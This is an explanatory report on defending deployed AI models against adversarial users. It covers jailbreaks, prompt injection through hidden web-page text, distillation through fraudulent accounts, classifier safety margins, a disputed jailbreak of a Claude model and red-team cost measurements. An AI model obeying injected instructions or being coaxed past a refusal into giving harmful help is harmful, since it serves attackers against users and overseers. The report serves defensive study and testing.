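# Securing Deployed AI Models Against Adversarial Users

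## Deployed AI systems and the users who attack them

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model and the accounts, filters, logs, access rules and staff its provider uses to operate it. The provider is the company that offers the model as a service, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some customers reach the model through the provider's own website or app, some through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and others through products that outside firms have built on the provider's programming interface (API). Most customers want help with code, writing or study, but a few try hard to get help that the provider has decided to withhold, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon.

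These adversarial users differ from ordinary intruders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a 2026 campaign against the company's models in which the attackers manipulated their exchanges with the model but broke no encryption and got into no database. Securing a system against such users is therefore a different job from guarding the model's files against theft or dealing with a model that misbehaves on its own.

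A deployed system can carry quite different risks from the model it runs on. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had yet applied. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Mythos 5 had fewer of them, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Open-weight models are the extreme case, because anyone can download their files and run them with none of the provider's safeguards.

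### The path of a request

A request passes through the account login, a check on the input, the model, a check on the output, and a log. When customers use the provider's own product, the provider controls all of these stages.

The login lets the provider treat users differently. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a wider range of security questions from accounts it rates as higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A classifier then usually checks the input. This smaller AI system reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those that look harmful. In OpenAI's image generator, for example, a monitor checks all the text and pictures a user supplies, stops the job if any of it breaks the rules, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

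The model sits between the two checks, and its developer has also trained it to decline dangerous requests. The output check is harder for text because chat products often show an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI may therefore hold back an answer from a user who seems suspicious while it runs further checks, and it shows nothing if the request fails them. Since relaunching Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic has instead told users when a request is blocked and passed the request to an older, less capable model.

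According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company requires prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Automated systems scan the stored text for harmful content.

When another company stands between the provider and the user, control over the user is divided. For example, the developer of a chemistry tutor for schools built on OpenAI's API holds the account with OpenAI, and only the developer knows who the pupils are. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it reveals no name or email address. OpenAI can use the identifier to block one offending pupil, whereas without it OpenAI may suspend the developer's whole organization over suspicious cybersecurity requests. Blocking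 a pupil works only if the developer stops that pupil from opening a new account. Some apps add another intermediary, a gateway that routes requests to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one such gateway that can pass the identifiers on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Cloud companies handle more of the path between user and model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is an AWS service that offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for what its end users type, while AWS runs automated abuse detection and can suspend the customer's access.

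Control of the Bedrock log has shifted twice in a few months. Before June 2026, model providers never saw Bedrock customers' traffic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Fable 5 then required customers to share their data with Anthropic for 30 days, and AWS told them it would leave AWS's security boundary. AWS has since dropped that requirement. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores Fable traffic itself for up to 30 days, its own staff may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it. Customers with confidential data have reason to prefer this, but Anthropic cannot search these logs for slow patterns of misuse and has to rely on AWS to look for them. Anthropic is also phasing in an option for some businesses to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control.

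### Jailbreaks and the layers that stop them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system so that it gives help its safeguards should have blocked. Suppose an AI chemistry tutor may explain anything in the course but must not give the answers to a graded worksheet. A wording that makes it reveal only the answer to question 4 is a narrow jailbreak, while one that works on nearly every question in the course is a universal jailbreak. An attack transfers if the same wording also works on another publisher's tutor.

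*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that the model M would refuse, and transforms it into a new prompt, T(P). The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the model's answer, M(T(P)), does what P asked. The judge compares the answer with P and disregards T(P), because the transformation may have hidden the attacker's purpose.

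This definition depends on whether the attacker obtained the output they wanted, which providers and jailbreakers often dispute. After Fable 5 came out, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known independent jailbreaker, posted screenshots of material on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, since a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. Requiring meaningful assistance fits the survey's definition, but requiring a breach of core safeguards gives the provider considerable discretion, because it decides which safeguards count as core.

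Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Engineers call the second kind of error a false positive. Providers can reduce misses at the expense of more false positives by setting a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find it frustrating. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier often gets answers only to harmless requests.

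No classifier setting catches every attack. The first generation of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which still leaves openings for anyone prepared to try many times. Providers therefore combine several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must beat all of them, an approach called defense in depth. Anthropic lists four layers for Fable 5: access controls, safety training of the model, classifiers, and offline monitoring of past traffic. In the school example, a pupil would have to get past the tutor's training and its filter, and could still be caught if a teacher read the log.

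Anthropic intended these layers to make any jailbreak of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and wanted monitoring to catch the successful ones quickly, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The statement adds that perfect resistance is probably beyond any provider today and that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks in the future.

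### Prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* defines as planting hidden or malicious instructions inside content that a model processes. For a provider's defenses, the difference that matters is who the attacker is. Suppose a teacher asks the chemistry tutor to summarize a web page that contains hidden text meant to mislead the model. The teacher is honest, and the attacker is the page's author, who may not have an account with the provider.

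The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a model in this position to an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its powers for the outsider's benefit. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises limiting the damage by restricting which internal systems the AI can reach and what actions it can trigger. Identity checks and account bans, which are central to the defense against jailbreaks, do little here because the account belongs to the victim.

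### Who the adversarial users are

Attackers differ in skill, money and patience. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks distinguishes expertise in the harmful field, such as hacking, from expertise in handling language models. Many attackers have only one of these skills.

Curious hobbyists usually have little money and no particular use for an exploit or a toxin, but some know well how the models behave and will keep trying to get past a refusal because they enjoy the challenge. Xu and colleagues found that most published attacks require no special access, only the public API or chat window. The main danger is that hobbyists post their methods online, where other people may need only a minute to copy a method that took weeks to find.

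Paid researchers attack AI systems with permission, a practice known as red-teaming. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. The institute employs specialists in attacking machine-learning systems who work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Time and money help researchers find jailbreaks, but they don't always need much of either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. They also relay Anthropic's warning that a researcher with no well-paid, legitimate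 place to report a jailbreak may sell it on a black market.

Criminals may know fraud or hacking well but have only a passable knowledge of models. They want to make money, so they are likely to switch to an easier system, including an open-weight model, after days of failed attempts. State groups can wait longer because they have salaried staff. They often already know how to break into networks, so a model may give them speed and reach more than knowledge. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes both groups, along with commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals. Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose them as the most notable it had found, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like.

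A rival company may attack a model to copy its abilities rather than to get harmful answers. It does this by distillation, which means sending huge numbers of prompts and training its own model on the replies. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes this as model extraction, the copying of a proprietary model through queries. It takes a lot of money and organization. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such companies spread their requests over APIs, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single firm sees them all, as the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described in a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026.

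A filter that judges one request at a time is poorly suited to detecting these attacks, because each prompt can look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that other methods can cut the data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a software flaw

Security teams have decades of practice with flaws in ordinary software. An engineer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and test that the attack no longer works. In SQL injection, the standard example, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a surname, and a vulnerable program runs them. Engineers fix this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text is treated only as data.

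A language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. An NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* says there is only ever "next token", the next fragment of text that the model predicts from everything before it. He was writing about prompt injection, but the same applies to jailbreaks, since the provider's written instructions and the user's request also reach the model as text. Developers also can't fix jailbreaks by deleting a faulty line of code. Xu and colleagues argue that many jailbreaks succeed because they exploit the general tendency of models to be helpful and follow instructions, which is what customers pay for. Defenders must also cover every route, because an attacker needs only one.

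In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with a retrained classifier, which by the end of the month blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Unlike a typical software patch, the classifier made the technique much less likely to work without eliminating it. The fix was quick, though, and a provider that runs its own model can deploy a new classifier to all users at once, without waiting for customers to install anything.

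People disagree about how reassuring this is. Google has stated that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and has preferred feedback buttons in its products to a formal disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, because a provider can often block a known jailbreak quickly at the classifier, while the learned behavior behind it stays in the model and may still be exploited with different wording.

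Anyone who runs or judges such a system faces two questions. When an attack developed on one model also works on another company's deployed system, is the cause a weakness common to all language models, or safeguards that the second company could have improved? And since no filter catches everything, which other safeguards does a provider need?

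## Deciding what the system must withstand

"Prevent misuse" is too vague a goal to test. Before a provider can test its safeguards, it has to decide which attackers it is defending against, what kind of help would let them do serious harm, and how much failure it can accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their answers.

### The ASL-3 standard of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 it included a standard called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that might significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" such a model.

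Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) turned this phrase into two tasks: identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way. It did not set a numerical target for the risk itself, because no solid statistics exist on how often AI helps people build weapons.

After consulting outside experts, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Much of the standard depends on this assumption. Someone who needs dozens of good answers can't rely on one lucky prompt, so the main danger is a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic tested for this in a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, where it asked red-teamers to get detailed answers to all eight of its questions about chemical weapons.

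The company also estimated that a highly effective universal jailbreak, one that anyone could find with an internet search, would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". This was a forecast, not a promise, but evidence could prove it wrong, for example if such a jailbreak circulated for a whole month.

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

- make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the system
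- use defense in depth
- show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools
- find and fix jailbreaks fast enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing that ability
- state in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable, and review it regularly
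- set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and show that other controls made up the difference
- document how the model would meet the same criteria when a partner, such as a cloud company, ran it

Anthropic's main analysis left out attackers who need only a little guidance and routes to a weapon other than those it had studied, because it thought both less likely. It did not claim strong protection against either. It acknowledged that others could read its policy more strictly, and that a non-expert might quickly get a usable plan and carry it out without further help. If so, a standard built around long-term guidance would miss a serious danger. Anthropic published the assumption, so critics can challenge it directly.

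### What the companies require in 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. For models that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. The classifiers must be at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers.

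Anthropic recommends that each leading developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models. For models that could help create new types of weapon, the argument should also cover well-funded teams, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons but gives no guarantee, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

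This commitment is looser than the original. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Outsiders can check more easily whether a company still runs its classifiers than whether its users have become more dangerous, but only the second check shows whether the safeguards are good enough.

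OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the size of the harm. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It sorts dangerous models into two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

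For each way the harm could occur, OpenAI picks safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a score it has to reach. A group of OpenAI leaders then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and top management makes the final decision. The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify the required level of assurance.

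The company faced this problem with Astra in September 2026. The 2025 framework did not contain a safeguard standard for Critical models, and called for a halt to further development until one existed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Its fairly specific goal was for the safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gave no pass mark for these tests, so a reader can't tell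 whether 91.5% is enough.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still bases its own decisions about the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

### Four categories of cyber request

Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a chemical weapon. Cybersecurity is harder because much of it is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. After relaunching Fable 5, Anthropic listed four categories of cyber requests that its classifiers should block.

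| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
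| Benign | Searching a company's logs for signs of a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. Defenders use some of the prohibited techniques too. For example, they regularly practice evading security software to test whether their own defenses detect it. Anthropic still prohibits help with evasion because real attackers use it often and it can do great harm.

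In the high-risk category, the same action can be legitimate work or a crime. For example, a hospital might hire a security firm to try to break into its network, a service known as penetration testing. The firm has the hospital's permission and a criminal doesn't, but their requests to the model may be identical, and the classifier can't detect the permission.

Finding software flaws is the hardest case, and Anthropic divides it between two categories. A company must find flaws in its code to fix them, and an attacker must find them to exploit them, so both may give the model the same code and ask the same question. Anthropic agrees with the long-held view among security experts that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and report them responsibly. Blocking all such work would therefore make software less secure.

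Anthropic instead decides which searches for flaws to block by how hard the flaws are to find. It considers a search low-risk if other models or tools can already find the same flaws. It wants to block "high-uplift" searches, which turn up flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools already available. Anthropic also blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

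A classifier will have trouble applying this rule. A request to check a program for mistakes might turn up a beginner's error or a flaw that only a few experts could have found, and nobody knows which until the model has checked the program. Classifying the model's answer instead of the request helps, because the flaw is visible by then, but the classifier still has to judge how hard it was to find. The correct classification also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

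### Choosing the size of the safety margin

A provider can widen its safety margin by blocking more of the uncertain cases. Typically, a classifier scores how harmful each request looks, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more requests.

Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are harmless.

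| Setting | Share of harmful requests blocked | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed per day | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 |
| Medium | 98% | 1% | 20 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 99.5% | 5% | 5 | 49,950 |

Moving the classifier from the loose setting to medium blocks 80 more harmful requests a day and 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 112 harmless requests for each harmful one. Moving from medium to strict blocks only 15 more harmful requests a day and another 39,960 harmless ones, or about 2,660 for each harmful one. At the strict setting, 98% of the requests the classifier blocks are harmless.

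The share of harmful requests matters as much as the quality of the classifier. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the medium setting would stop 98 of them and still block almost 10,000 harmless ones. The provider would then block about 100 harmless requests for each attack it stopped, instead of about ten. A margin that makes sense for a dangerous subject with many attackers may therefore be too wide for a subject with few.

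The harm from missed requests depends on whether an attacker can reuse a method that worked, not just on how many requests get through. At the medium setting, an attacker whose attempts each have an independent 2% chance of success would need about 50 tries for each answer. Getting 30 answers would take about 1,500 tries, and that many blocked requests from one account would be easy to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works on many questions. The provider can tolerate some scattered misses, but a single universal jailbreak could defeat the classifier even if its average score looked excellent.

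The margin causes some legitimate users to be blocked by mistake. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 at its launch but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Many of the blocked users are probably defenders, because ordinary security work looks more like an attack than most other work does.

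Providers can also reduce both kinds of error at once by improving the classifier or the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that a later update to the model's biology classifier blocked far fewer harmless requests than at launch, while keeping a safety margin. A provider can therefore launch with a wide margin and narrow it later.

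### The dispute over what counts as a breach

A provider and an attacker can have different goals in mind, as they did when Pliny the Liberator claimed in June 2026 to have "liberated" Fable 5 by getting around its safety layer. Pliny published screenshots of the model's answers, along with what was supposedly its system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before any user's request.

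According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed Fable 5 to continue after it refused, which is a known weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic said its strongest protections against the worst risks were classifiers that run separately from the model and stay on even when a user talks the model out of a refusal. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published answers, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

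Anthropic has the better argument about the system prompt. It publishes its system prompts, so revealing one does not bypass any safeguard.

Its argument about refusals is weaker. Anthropic counts the model's training as a layer of defense. A method that reliably gets the model to continue after refusing defeats that layer, even if the classifiers still work, and leaves one less obstacle for an attacker who later gets past them. Users also have good reason to call it a jailbreak when a model gives an answer it has just refused to give.

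But Pliny's screenshots would show a serious failure only if they contained help that was hard to get elsewhere, and Anthropic says they did not. Both sides could be right, since Pliny may have beaten one safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous. Outsiders can't fully settle the matter because Anthropic holds the usage records and carried out the review itself. Anthropic published its list of what the classifiers should block only after the relaunch. Publishing it before launch would have avoided part of the argument.

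That same month, the Amazon researchers reported that Fable 5 had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the researchers' method had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5.

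However, developing an exploit is high-risk dual use under the categories Anthropic published afterwards, and the classifiers should block it. The same code therefore looks like a failure when judged by the kind of request, but a minor matter when judged by what the attacker gained. The US government took the report seriously enough to order restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend the model.

### Comparing the harm with what other tools can do

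Anthropic's defense in both disputes depended on the principle that a provider should measure harm against what attackers could do anyway. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would earn the lowest rating today, because every scanner now detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

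There is a good case for this principle. If a criminal can get the same help from another model in a minute, blocking the request protects almost nobody and takes a useful tool away from defenders. Without considering what is available elsewhere, a provider would also have to treat the contents of any chemistry textbook as dangerous.

The main objection is that the baseline rises every time a provider releases a stronger model. Suppose several companies take turns releasing models, and each new one can find 10% more flaws than the best model before it. After twelve releases, the newest model can find about three times as many flaws as the best model at the start. Each company could truthfully say it had added little, but attackers would still be far more capable than before.

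Companies can prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic's ASL-3 report measured harm against the tools available to attackers in 2023, and its 2026 policy gives the AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new types of weapon. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's rating scale for cyber jailbreaks has a moving baseline, so its test is stricter for weapons than for hacking. This may be partly because defenders need up-to-date tools to find flaws before attackers do, whereas few people need help with weapons.

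A fixed date also has a drawback, because a provider may eventually be blocking help that anyone can get from an open-weight model. To allow for this, OpenAI lets itself relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but may not stop it, because developers can still lower their safeguards toward the level of the least careful one.

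The comparison is also easy to get wrong. Two models may both be able to find a certain flaw, but if one does it in an hour for a few dollars and the other needs a week of expert guidance, the first helps attackers much more. When OpenAI tests whether a risk is new, it considers whether someone could already cause the same harm at the same scale and cost. Both models also need to be compared on the same task, since confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it in a large program.

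The two baselines suit different decisions. When a provider receives a report of a jailbreak, it needs to know what an attacker gains from the jailbreak today, so comparing it with current tools makes sense. When the provider decides what a new model must withstand, a fixed-date baseline is safer because it counts the gradual increase in danger that the provider's own earlier models have contributed to.

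## Measuring how hard the system is to break

Once a provider decides what its system must withstand, it has to test whether the system does. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testers measure how much effort a break takes. They record the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, the money spent per jailbreak found, the hours paid testers spend without finding one, or how many known jailbreaks still work. Some also report the share of attempts that succeed.

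These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. In mid-2026, one tester reported that 91 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.8, and another tried 1,500 attacks on it without finding a universal jailbreak. The results are compatible because the second tester used a much stricter definition of success.

### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute records how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak for a system. The jailbreak must reliably produce forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the specialists have succeeded against every system they have tested.

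The time needed to break some systems has risen sharply. Davies gave three comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about his team's work at the institute.

| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date: two leading systems released six months apart, tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Topic: the same model, tested on other harmful topics and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
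| Provider: recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The time needed to break a system varies so much by topic because companies have concentrated on defending against a narrow set of biological requests, and some of the models that monitor conversations cover only those. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend. A long time to break the system on biology is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists requests for help with cyberattacks.

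More capable models are not much harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the smaller models that monitor it have not kept up. The institute attributes most of the progress to the money and work that companies put into their defenses, so a provider can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

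Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and each figure rests on very few finds. If finds came at random and at a constant rate, a single find after seven hours would be consistent with an average search time of about 2 to 280 hours. Real searches are less random because experts learn from their failures, but a difference between five and seven hours still means little.

The result also depends on what the expert already knows. The ten-minute break used a public attack, so it mainly showed that the provider had not blocked something widely known. The seven-hour break required a new attack, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar one. The institute does not name the systems it compares, so readers can use the figures to follow the industry's progress but not to choose a provider.

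In spring 2026, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Davies had reported only ten minutes for topics outside biology. The longer time suggests that serious defenses have spread to cybersecurity, although the two figures come from different models.

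OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Testing before launch often has this difficulty because the provider fixes what the testers find. The published result then describes a different system from the one customers get, and only another test can show whether the fixes worked.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, expert hours become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break, and the cost of running the search matters more.

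### FAR.AI's test of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate the cost of jailbreaks. The researchers ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026.

The test began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The test covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half asked for specific technical information without stating a purpose, and the other half were openly malicious.

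Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages:

1. They tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests per domain, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests in the domain.

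They called a candidate a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
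| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The expert's contribution was larger than it looks from the totals, because the expert made half as many attempts. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with this expert's experience could expect to break Grok 4.5 on the first or second try. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, so a provider could have found those weak points with a cheap automated test.

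The test conditions were nearly identical across models. The researchers sent every request through the providers' ordinary APIs. They ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, but first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at only a medium setting. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference slightly disadvantaged the two models that came out best.

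Testers also found no universal jailbreak for the earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In biology, testers with expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

GPT-5.5's score of zero may also overstate its security. It resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's candidate attacks, yet the AI Security Institute had needed only six hours to break an earlier version of its safeguards. OpenAI's updates may explain the different results, but so may the test method. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and excluded any that adapt to a model's responses, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A zero on their test therefore means that a system resists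 common, ready-made attacks, which is a minimum that FAR.AI wants every leading developer to meet.

The test's automated graders also missed many successful attempts. They judged whether each answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained harmful detail. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the graders missed successes evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where they missed a third, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67% and fail to qualify.

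The misses can't have been that even, since ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 did qualify. Still, FAR.AI also found no biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that finding deserves less trust than the rest. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI look sounder because the staff checked 200 randomly chosen attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found none that succeeded.

The graders did not check whether the answers were correct, so FAR.AI could count a jailbreak as universal even if it produced detailed but wrong instructions. The AI Security Institute would reject such a jailbreak.

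The security company F5's ranking agreed with FAR.AI's at the top and bottom. According to F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), Fable 5 entered the ranking in August at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Such rankings become outdated quickly. On a later version, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High is third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

### What the dollar figures mean

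FAR.AI calculated the price per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by dividing what it spent on querying each model by the number of jailbreaks it found. The total was therefore about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks × $58) and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278), or roughly $4 and $5 per candidate. These totals exclude the cost of building the search software.

The cost estimate is approximate because it is based on 18 successes. Within the usual margin of error, the true success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be from about 1.1% to 2.8%, which would put the average cost between roughly $180 and $440.

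FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also reports that breaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone costs $24. A search limited to one domain costs less because it needs only about a fifth of the queries.

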